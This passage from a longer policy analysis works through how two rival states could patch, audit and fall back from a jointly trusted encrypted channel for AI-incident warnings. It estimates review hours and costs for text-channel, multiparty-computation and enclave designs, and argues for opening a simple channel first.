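4. Both states build the program and compare hashes using commitments, as they did for the original version.
5. Both sign a release record with the hashes of the package and the binary, a version number and the date of installation.
6. They run the new version on spare devices for a week.
7. They install it at an agreed hour, exchange a test message and keep the old binary.

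The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, lets a system require several signatures before it trusts a release. These must include signatures from each state, because if any two were enough and State A held two keys, it could approve a release alone. Each state could hold three keys and need two of them to sign, so losing one key wouldn't block updates and a thief would need to steal two. A separate computer can check the signatures before installation, which avoids adding code to the message program.

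Keeping the old version ready is hard because The Update Framework rejects versions older than the one a system already has. This prevents an attacker from bringing back an old flaw. The two states can allow an exception by signing a new release record that gives the old binary a higher version number.

Engineers also mustn't restore the old disk along with the old program, because that would return the serial number to an earlier value. The cipher in the message format described earlier uses the serial number as its starting value. If the program encrypts two different messages with the same key and serial number, an eavesdropper can learn about both texts and, with some ciphers, can forge messages afterwards. The engineers have to carry over the current serial number or load a new key.

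### A 40-line fix to the 5,000-line program

Suppose State A's programmers find a mistake in the code that turns four-digit telegraph codes into Chinese characters. Certain messages make the program write past the end of its memory, so their sender could take over the receiving computer. The fix changes 40 lines in three functions totalling 150 lines. Another 250 lines call these functions or use their results. State B's reviewers must therefore read about 400 lines, or 8% of the program. At 150 lines an hour, that takes each reviewer less than three hours, compared with 33 for the whole program.

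| Part of the audit | After the fix |
| --- | --- |
| Specification and algorithms | Still valid, because the fix only makes the program do what the specification already required |
| Source code review | Repeat for about 400 lines |
| Proofs | Rerun them all by computer, and write new ones for the changed functions |
| Build | Repeat in full in both countries |
| Compiler checks | Still valid if every tool has the same hash as before |
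| Reading of the binary | Repeat for the 400 lines, and account for every other difference |
| Inspection of the chips | Still valid |
| Attestation values and reference recordings | Replace, because they describe the old version |
| Seals | Replace if engineers had to open the device |

Reading the binary takes longest, about ten hours for the 400 lines at five instructions a line and 200 instructions an hour. With several people working in parallel, State B could finish everything except the week of testing in two or three days.

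The reviewers can skip the other 4,600 lines only if the changed code can't interfere with them. In C, any function can overwrite any part of the program's memory, so a mistake in the fix could change how unrelated code behaves. A proof that the whole program is memory-safe rules this out, and some programming languages rule it out for most code. But if State A had already supplied such a proof, this flaw should have been impossible. The two states would need to find out whether the proof left out the flawed function or relied on a false assumption, because the same gap might affect other parts of the program.

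Proofs about the functions that call the changed code remain valid as long as that code still has the properties the proofs rely on. Using separate programs for sending and receiving reduces the work further. This fix affects only the receiving program, so the sending program should have the same hash as before. If it does, State B knows without reading any code that the patch hasn't added a way to leak its officers' drafts through outgoing messages.

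The European Union's certification scheme for security products uses a similar partial review. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025), a minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one needs a re-evaluation, which reuses any earlier results that still apply. The regulation gives the repair of an exploitable flaw as an example of a major change, however few lines the repair takes.

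Several minor changes together can also count as a major one under these rules. State A and State B need a similar provision because a saboteur could spread a fault over several patches that each look harmless. They could agree to review the whole program again once patches have changed a total of 500 lines, which would take 12 or 13 fixes of this size.

### An emergency patch

If attackers may already know about the flaw, even three days can be too long. The European Commission's rules let a manufacturer install a patch for a critical flaw while the laboratory is still re-evaluating it. The manufacturer has to submit the patch within five working days, and the original certification must have covered its procedure for issuing patches. Two governments could adapt this as follows:

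1. Whoever confirms the flaw telephones the other state. Both stop the affected program and switch to a fallback.
2. State A sends the patch with a message that triggers the flaw, and State B tries the message on an isolated computer.
3. Within 24 hours, two reviewers from each state read the changed functions, rerun the proofs and compare new builds.
4. Both states sign a release record that expires after five working days.
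5. They install the patch at the same time and exchange a test message.
6. They complete the routine review before the record expires. If they don't, they go back to the fallback.

The procedure shortens the review but still requires both signatures, because State A could abuse an emergency. It could keep a real flaw secret until a crisis, then announce it and rely on State B to sign the patch without reading it properly. A hurried fix can also do harm without bad intentions, as Huawei's 2019 repair did when it switched off other protections.

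The two states can reduce this danger by limiting emergency patches to changes that reject more messages. In the example, three new lines could refuse any message that contains one of the dangerous codes. Reviewers can read three lines in minutes, and at worst such a patch should only block a legitimate message. The 40-line fix can then follow as a routine patch. If State B can't accept the patch, it shouldn't return to the old version, which both states now know how to attack.

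### Reporting a flaw or keeping it for spying

This procedure starts only if the state that finds the flaw reports it. Suppose State B finds one and could gain G by using it to spy on State A. If State B runs the same program, State A or a third country may find the flaw and use it against State B. Call the probability of this p and the damage L. Leaving aside the diplomatic cost of being caught, State B gains from keeping the flaw secret if

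`G > p × L`

If G is 10 and L is 100, secrecy is worthwhile only when p is below 10%. If State B doesn't run the program, L is zero and secrecy is always worthwhile. The drawback of separately written programs is therefore that each state can look for flaws in the other's program without putting its own at risk. The states still share an interest in reporting mistakes in the specification, which affect both.

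AI probably makes secrecy less attractive when both states run the same code. If State B's model found the flaw in 5,000 lines of code, State A's may find it next month, so p is higher than it used to be. But the message filter described earlier lowers p for State B, and a one-way link lowers G.

Friedman, Moore and Procaccia (2010) used two mathematical games to study whether states secure their own systems or prepare to attack others. In one game states can only stockpile flaws, and in the other they can also attack. The researchers predicted that in both games at least one state would have an incentive to prepare for attack instead of securing its own systems. The games don't describe a channel that both states want to keep working, but there is evidence that depending on the same software isn't enough to make a state secure it. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published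 attack tools that almost certainly came from the NSA. The tools exploited flaws in security products that American companies also used, and several of those flaws were apparently not publicly known until then.

### Disclosure rules in Washington, Beijing and Brussels

The tools dated from 2013. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* estimates that the NSA was then probably keeping dozens of flaws secret each year, largely without consulting the rest of the government. The White House took more control in 2014. That year, according to OODA Loop, the NSA's director testified that the default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies use. The White House later published the rules, which put the National Security Council in charge, as Defense Daily reported in *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*.

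A program that Washington runs should fall under this default. But agencies can still argue for withholding a flaw, and Beijing can't check what they decide. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity doesn't settle the matter. According to the June issue of *Policy Pulse*, it covers how the government should measure AI models' ability to find flaws, but not how those flaws reach the people who have to fix them.

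Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains. The rules also bar researchers from publishing details before a fix is available or sharing them with any foreign organization except the product's supplier. If China had written the message program, these rules would seem to stop a Chinese researcher from warning Washington, while the ministry might know about the flaw before there was a patch. An agreement could solve this by naming both governments as joint suppliers.

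It should also set deadlines. Since September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to make successive reports within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. State A and State B could allow 24 hours from confirming a flaw to reporting it, and 14 days for a complete repair. If either state misses a deadline, the other could suspend the program until the late state signs a fix. This would be a better penalty than publishing the flaw, as independent researchers often do when a supplier is late, because publication would expose both states.

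Neither state can prove when the other first found a flaw, so the reporting deadline is hard to enforce. The deadline works better for outside researchers, who can send their findings to both governments at once.

### When the two states can't agree on a patch

With a working fallback, neither government has to choose between running a program with a known flaw and signing a patch it hasn't read. The options cover different failures:

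| Fallback | Still works if | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second, independently written program | The flaw is in the first program's code | It needs its own audit and patches, and may share mistakes in the specification |
| A stored set of one-time keys | The cipher or the message program fails | Encrypting by hand is slow, and the keys can run out |
| The existing telephone line | All the new software fails | People can mishear, and the other side may not answer |

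A second program is the most convenient replacement because officers can keep sending the same kinds of messages. It should use different libraries and be ready to start on its own computer. But keeping it ready roughly doubles the auditing work, which is hard to justify if the channel carries only a few warnings a year.

One-time keys cost much less. An officer can write a message in telegraph code, add each digit to the next digit on a printed key sheet, keep only the last digit of each sum, and read the result out over any line. A 119-character message has 476 digits, which take about 24 minutes to encrypt at 20 digits a minute and about as long to decrypt. The sheets would still work if a cipher failed, which has been a more realistic concern since the announcements of December 2026. The sheets alone don't protect a message from being changed, so the officers should also confirm the important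 figures by telephone.

The telephone is the best channel for the first hours of an emergency because it needs no new code and both sides already know how to use it. But interpreters can make mistakes and AI can imitate an official's voice, so the officers should agree on code words when they meet to exchange keys. It is harder to prepare for political problems, such as one side refusing a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined a call between the two defence ministers.

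## How much audit effort an AI incident channel needs

State B audits the program before launch and again whenever the code changes, so even a year-long audit adds no time to a warning sent during an incident. An emergency patch is an exception, because the states may have to use a fallback while they review it. The audit does delay the channel's opening, and if an incident happens before then, the two governments have to manage without the channel.

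The time needed to read the code is the easiest part to estimate:

`reading hours = (lines of code ÷ lines read per hour) × readers × passes`

Suppose State B has four readers who each read the whole program twice, at 100 lines an hour. One reading of State A's 5,000 lines takes 50 hours, so the audit takes 50 × 4 × 2 = 400 hours. A program of 500,000 lines would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 person-years at 1,800 hours a year.

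### How fast people can read code carefully

A reader who only follows the code might manage 150 lines an hour, but one who also notes the requirement behind each line and looks for sabotage will be slower. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied programmers who reviewed their own work and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Even so, the reviews caught only somewhat more than half of the defects.

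*Bugdar* (2025), a paper on an AI review tool, reports that two security engineers spent ten days auditing 10,000 lines of blockchain code and still missed some of the vulnerabilities. Assuming eight-hour days, each engineer read 125 lines an hour if both read everything, or about 63 if they divided the code between them. A rate of 100 lines an hour is therefore plausible.

Readers also do worse when they take on too much code at once. CMCrossroads, a website for software engineers, described a large case study in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review at once. State B's readers should therefore split the 5,000 lines into about 25 two-hour sittings.

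Having several people read the code helps because one person can easily overlook a flaw. In an experiment with about 150 developers, *Less is More* (2022) found that 37% noticed one planted vulnerability and 53% noticed another. Four people reading independently would have an 84% chance of catching the harder one between them. Developers told to focus on security were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability as those who weren't. Some of the others said they had been looking at the code's structure or readability.

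Large teams take more effort, however. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) analyzed data from 2,529 NASA inspections of designs, test plans and code. Inspections with the recommended number of people found an average of 14 defects, compared with 7 for the others, but found fewer per hour of work. Teams of six to eight seemed to find the most defects, while teams of one to four took the least effort. Inspections that kept to the recommended reading speed also found more defects overall, but there was no significant difference in those since 1995.

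### What published audits cost

Commercial audits give a rough check on the formula. On its *Cryptography* page, the American security company Trail of Bits lists 59 public reviews that took 334 person-weeks in total. The average review took under six person-weeks, or about 226 hours, a little more than half of the 400 hours in the example. NCC Group (2023), another security company, spent 40 person-days, or 320 hours, on three cryptographic libraries.

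The same audit effort can produce very different results. Trail of Bits' *Go Crypto Libraries* (2025) describes a 12-week review of the cryptography that comes with the programming language Go. The review found six issues, none more than minor. The only one with a severity rating was in an old component that the Go team no longer supports (Shoemaker and Valsorda, *Go Cryptography Security Audit*, 2025). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes another 12-week review, of a system in which WhatsApp's AI features read messages inside enclaves. That review found 28 issues, eight of them severe. The severe ones could have let attackers get around the system's privacy protections, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Go's libraries were mature and did a narrow job, while the WhatsApp system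 was new and had many interacting parts.

Prices are harder to find. In *I Replaced a $100K Security Audit with a CI Pipeline*, Chkheidze reported quotes of $80,000 to $120,000 for a two-week audit of a cryptographic library. Assuming two auditors, that is $20,000 to $30,000 per person-week. This is one programmer's account, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Commercial auditors also have an easier job than State B's reviewers. Their client normally wants them to find the flaws, answers questions honestly and hasn't planted any. State B's reviewers will probably need more time for the same number of lines of code.

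### Counting the lines in three designs

State B has to count all the code that could harm it, including the operating system and libraries. In a text channel built on seL4, the small kernel proposed for CATALINK, State A's program has 5,000 lines. The kernel's proofs cover most of its code but leave out about 1,500 lines. If the hardware is simple, a reasonable allowance for drivers and start-up software is another 3,500 lines, which brings the total to 10,000.

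A more comfortable device would need much more code. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer, learned the programming language Rust to work on Xous, a small operating system for a secure handheld device called Precursor. In bunniestudios' *Rust* (2022), he reported that he had since written over 100,000 lines of code. A high estimate for a text channel is therefore 100,000 lines.

For secure multiparty computation, one comparison is software that lets several computers produce a digital signature together without any of them holding the whole key. Trail of Bits spent 6.4 weeks auditing one such program, Robust ECDSA, and two weeks on another that creates the shared keys. At 100 lines an hour, 8.4 weeks is enough to read about 34,000 lines once, so 30,000 lines is a plausible size for the two together. The text channel's 10,000 lines bring the total to 40,000. A general-purpose computation library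 running on a larger operating system might bring it to 500,000.

Enclave systems that run AI models are far larger. bunniestudios put the Linux kernel at over 25 million lines, and the libraries for the model could add another 5 million. A machine uses only part of the kernel because much of the code supports other hardware. Removing all the unnecessary code from the kernel and the libraries might leave 2 million lines.

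### A budget for each design

The budget below covers State B's work if State A has written the software. It uses four readers, two passes and 100 lines an hour throughout. The other entries are rough allowances, based on these assumptions:

- Reviewers have to settle every defect they find, even if most are harmless. CMCrossroads expects 20 to 30 per thousand lines in mature code and at least 50 in new code. At 20 per thousand and one hour each, this adds a quarter to the reading time.
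- If AI writes the proof for the text channel, State B mainly has to read about 850 lines of specification and run its own checks. The high figure for multiparty computation is about 20,000 hours, as much as the 11 person-years that went into seL4's first proof.
- Two people reading the binary need about 50 hours per thousand lines of source code. Reading a small compiler of 30,000 lines takes 2,400 hours under the formula, so it becomes the cheaper choice above 48,000 lines. The enclave system needs a mainstream compiler, and the high figure covers reading only a million lines of it.
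- Hardware work for the first two designs ranges from buying and sealing ordinary computers to photographing the circuits of a simple chip.

| Work for State B, in hours | Text channel | Multiparty computation | Enclave system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the code | 800–8,000 | 3,200–40,000 | 160,000–2,400,000 |
| Settling findings | 200–2,000 | 800–10,000 | 40,000–600,000 |
| Specification and algorithms | 200–800 | 800–4,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
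| Proof | 300–3,000 | 1,500–20,000 | 5,000–50,000 |
| Build and compiler | 600–3,000 | 2,200–10,000 | 10,000–80,000 |
| Hardware | 500–4,000 | 500–4,000 | No known method |
| Total | 2,600–20,800 | 9,000–88,000 | 217,000–3,140,000, plus hardware |
| Person-years | 1.4–12 | 5–49 | 121–1,744, plus hardware |

At $25,000 per person-week, the low figure for the text channel comes to about $1.6 million, a small sum for a government. The Huawei centre, with its 39 staff, could do that work in two weeks, but would need about three years to do the work in the low figure for the enclave.

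A government is unlikely to spend 1,744 person-years reading an enclave system, so in practice it would have to leave most of the code unread. Commercial audits already do this. NCC Group spent 115 person-days auditing WhatsApp's AI message summaries (*Public Report*, 2025). With Trail of Bits' 12 weeks, the total is about 1,400 hours, enough to read 140,000 lines once.

These audits also rely on assumptions that State B can't make. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a review of a similar system at Google, on which ten consultants spent 100 person-days. The review did not cover AMD's enclave technology. The reviewers concluded that the system gives users strong protection against dishonest employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. That protection may be enough for someone who trusts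 Google as a company, but State B needs protection from the whole organization that runs the machine.

Multiparty computation can't replace the enclave here. It can handle simple tasks, such as producing a signature, but according to Anderson and colleagues, running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

If State B writes its own software for a text channel or a multiparty computation, the two states only have to agree on the specification and algorithms. In the low estimates, reaching that agreement takes State B 200 hours for the text channel and 800 for the computation. State B still has to check its own code, but it can use programmers it trusts and doesn't have to look for faults planted by State A. State B can't write its own software in this way for an enclave that holds both states' secrets.

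### Which assumption changes the total most

The number of lines matters far more than how quickly people read them. Starting from the low estimate for the text channel, each change below affects only the reading time:

| Assumption that changes | Reading hours |
| --- | --- |
| None (10,000 lines, 100 lines an hour, four readers, two passes) | 800 |
| Readers manage 200 lines an hour | 400 |
| Readers manage only 63 lines an hour | 1,270 |
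| Eight readers instead of four | 1,600 |
| 100,000 lines, for a more comfortable device | 8,000 |
| 25 million lines, for the whole Linux kernel | 2,000,000 |

Even if the device needs only a tenth of the Linux kernel, reviewers would spend 200,000 hours reading that code. State B can therefore save more time by refusing a large operating system than by finding faster reviewers.

Grosse, who proposed CATALINK, pointed out that the kernel also must change slowly enough for people to review it but quickly enough to get urgent fixes. He suggested a very small version of Linux or OpenBSD, another free operating system. Either would be easier to program for than seL4, but reviewers would have to read much more unproved code.

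A feature that looks minor can also add a lot of audit work. If State A adds a 20,000-line library so that officers can send photographs, State B needs 1,600 more hours to read it, twice the reading time for the whole low-end text channel. Both governments should therefore check how many lines a feature brings before State A adds it.

### What AI reviewers could save

AI can read code much faster than people. The tool in the *Bugdar* paper processed 23,644 lines in 790 seconds, about 30 lines a second. At that speed, it would finish State A's program in under three minutes and the Linux kernel in about ten days. Newer models may be slower because they reason for longer, but governments can run many copies at once.

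If AI replaced one of the two reading passes for a text channel, State B would save only 400 of the 2,600 hours, or about 15%, because most of the work isn't reading. AI could also write the proofs, but the low budget already assumes this. A proof doesn't necessarily save much reading time. If State B's experts read a specification at 20 lines an hour because every line matters, four of them need 340 hours to read 850 lines twice, nearly as long as reading the 5,000 lines of code.

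AI would save far more hours on the enclave system. Two million lines might contain 80,000 functions. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged 5% of them, people would have to check 4,000 false alarms. At an hour each, the checks would take 4,000 hours, instead of the 200,000 that the low budget allows for reading code and settling findings. The total would fall from 217,000 hours to about 21,000, roughly the high estimate for a text channel.

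This takes less effort but gives State B less assurance, since State A can test any faults it plants against similar models beforehand. It also doesn't reduce the work of auditing the hardware. State B would have to decide whether to accept a system whose code almost no human had read.

In a small program, State B might do better to add AI to the human review than to cut the number of readers. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* reports that the company's AI agents found seven real bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptographic library. One was a critical rounding error in code that lets several parties share an RSA key. An AI search of a text channel would take a few hours, and State B could repeat it with every new model.

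### How much auditing is enough

State B could go on auditing forever, so it needs a reason to stop. One rule is to continue as long as

`reduction in the chance of failure × harm from a failure > cost of the extra work`

A second pass over the 10,000 lines would take 400 hours and cost about $250,000. In the earlier example in which the reviewers shared a blind spot, they found 60% of planted faults in one pass and 72% in two. If State B thinks there is a 50% chance that State A planted a fault, the second pass lowers the chance that a fault was planted and missed from 20% to 14%. The pass is worth paying for if a failure would cost more than about $4 million, and a false alarm between two nuclear-armed states could cost vastly more.

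A fifth pass would lower the chance by less than 0.05 percentage points. It would pay for itself only if a failure cost over $500 million. Even if the harm could be that large, State B would do better to spend the money on a check that could catch flaws these passes miss, such as a proof or a closer look at the hardware.

The rule is useful for comparing two functions of the same channel, even though the percentages are guesses and nobody can put a reliable price on a diplomatic crisis. Suppose the program can send only a 34-byte alert in the format described earlier, with a serial number, a time, a type of incident and an authentication tag. The alert might mean "serious incident involving an AI model, expect a telephone call". The computer holds no drafts, and a false alert does limited harm if officers always telephone before acting.

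Now suppose State A wants to send technical data, such as samples of malicious code that an AI model wrote or records of what the model did. State B would want to study these quickly, perhaps with automatic tools. The software then has to handle more file formats, and a hostile file could attack the computer that opens it. State B's replies may also reveal secrets about its own networks. Even without a break-in, false data could do great harm if it led State B to block internet traffic or shut down a system.

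More functions therefore make a failure both more likely and more harmful. OpenSSL's developers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines they added. At that rate, a program of 5,000 lines would start with about 5 vulnerabilities and one of 500,000 lines with about 500. Finding 95% of them would take reviewers a hundred times as many hours for the large program, and would still leave about 25 there but probably none in the small one.

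State B could reasonably accept the low budget, with two passes and a one-way link, if the channel carries only bare alerts. If it carries technical data, State B should ask for at least a proof of the code that reads the files, and should open the files only on an isolated computer. It should share an enclave only if it could tolerate losing every secret it puts inside.

### Opening a simple channel first

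The two governments could open a simple channel once its audit is complete and add other functions later. A team of six people, each working 150 hours a month, would need about three months for the low text budget and ten months for the low multiparty budget. The low enclave budget would take them 20 years. Even a team of 60 would need two years, and by then the hardware might be out of date.

Waiting also carries risk. If there is a 10% chance each year of an incident in which the channel would help, the chance of at least one during a two-year wait is 19%. Governments can use the telephone for part of this period, despite the drawbacks described earlier.

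A simple channel can also take on new uses without new code. In July 2021, after groups in Russia carried out a series of ransomware attacks on American infrastructure, President Biden and other officials said that the two governments regularly communicated about such incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Hotlines for the Digital Age* says that they used channels originally meant for nuclear crises. *Last Chance*, the report that describes CATALINK, says that governments might also use that system for pandemics or accidents at nuclear power stations once it had proved reliable for nuclear crises.

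Regular use would also show whether the channel works. The Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security warned that an emergency network that goes unused will probably fail when people need it. They wanted senior officials and their staff to practise using it outside a crisis. If the two states open a simple channel early, their officers can practise on it while the reviewers work on the next function. The two audit teams would also have worked together once and settled some disputes before reaching the harder code.

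Grosse proposed starting with something even less sensitive than a hotline. Rival militaries would jointly run a server for public keys, which are not secret, and build a hotline once that had worked. This would let them practise joint auditing at low risk. But a key server wouldn't carry warnings of an incident, so it makes more sense as practice for a long project than as the first stage of a channel that two governments want soon.

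There are serious arguments against launching in stages. If State B receives only a bare alert that a serious incident has happened, it may assume the worst without knowing enough to act, especially if nobody answers the telephone. Officers who need to send more than the channel allows may turn to ordinary email, which nobody has audited for this purpose. Allowing 119 characters of Chinese text, as in the 512-byte format, would reduce these problems with little extra audit effort.

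Leaders might also lose interest once they have announced a working channel. The money for the second stage could disappear, leaving the two states with a channel too limited for most incidents. Or, after a successful first year, officials might press engineers to add attachments to the existing program without a full audit. Each addition would look small compared with the existing program, and State B might find it awkward to refuse something its own officers had asked for.

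The first version also ties the states to decisions they make early. If they later need a longer message or another kind of key, they have to change the specification, both devices and all the proofs. Designing everything at once could avoid some of this rework. It would also let each government see what the other eventually wants from the channel before either commits.

The case for starting small is still stronger because the two audits differ so much in length. If later functions need a different design, repeating the low text budget would take State B about a year and a half of one person's work. Waiting for an enclave system could leave the governments without a channel for years, and nobody yet knows how to complete the hardware part of that audit.

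The governments can limit the drawbacks by putting each new function on a separate device, with its own keys and audit. The computer that receives alerts then keeps the same binary and hash, however many functions they add elsewhere. The governments could also write the date for reviewing the second stage into the original agreement, so that either side has to say openly if it no longer wants to continue.
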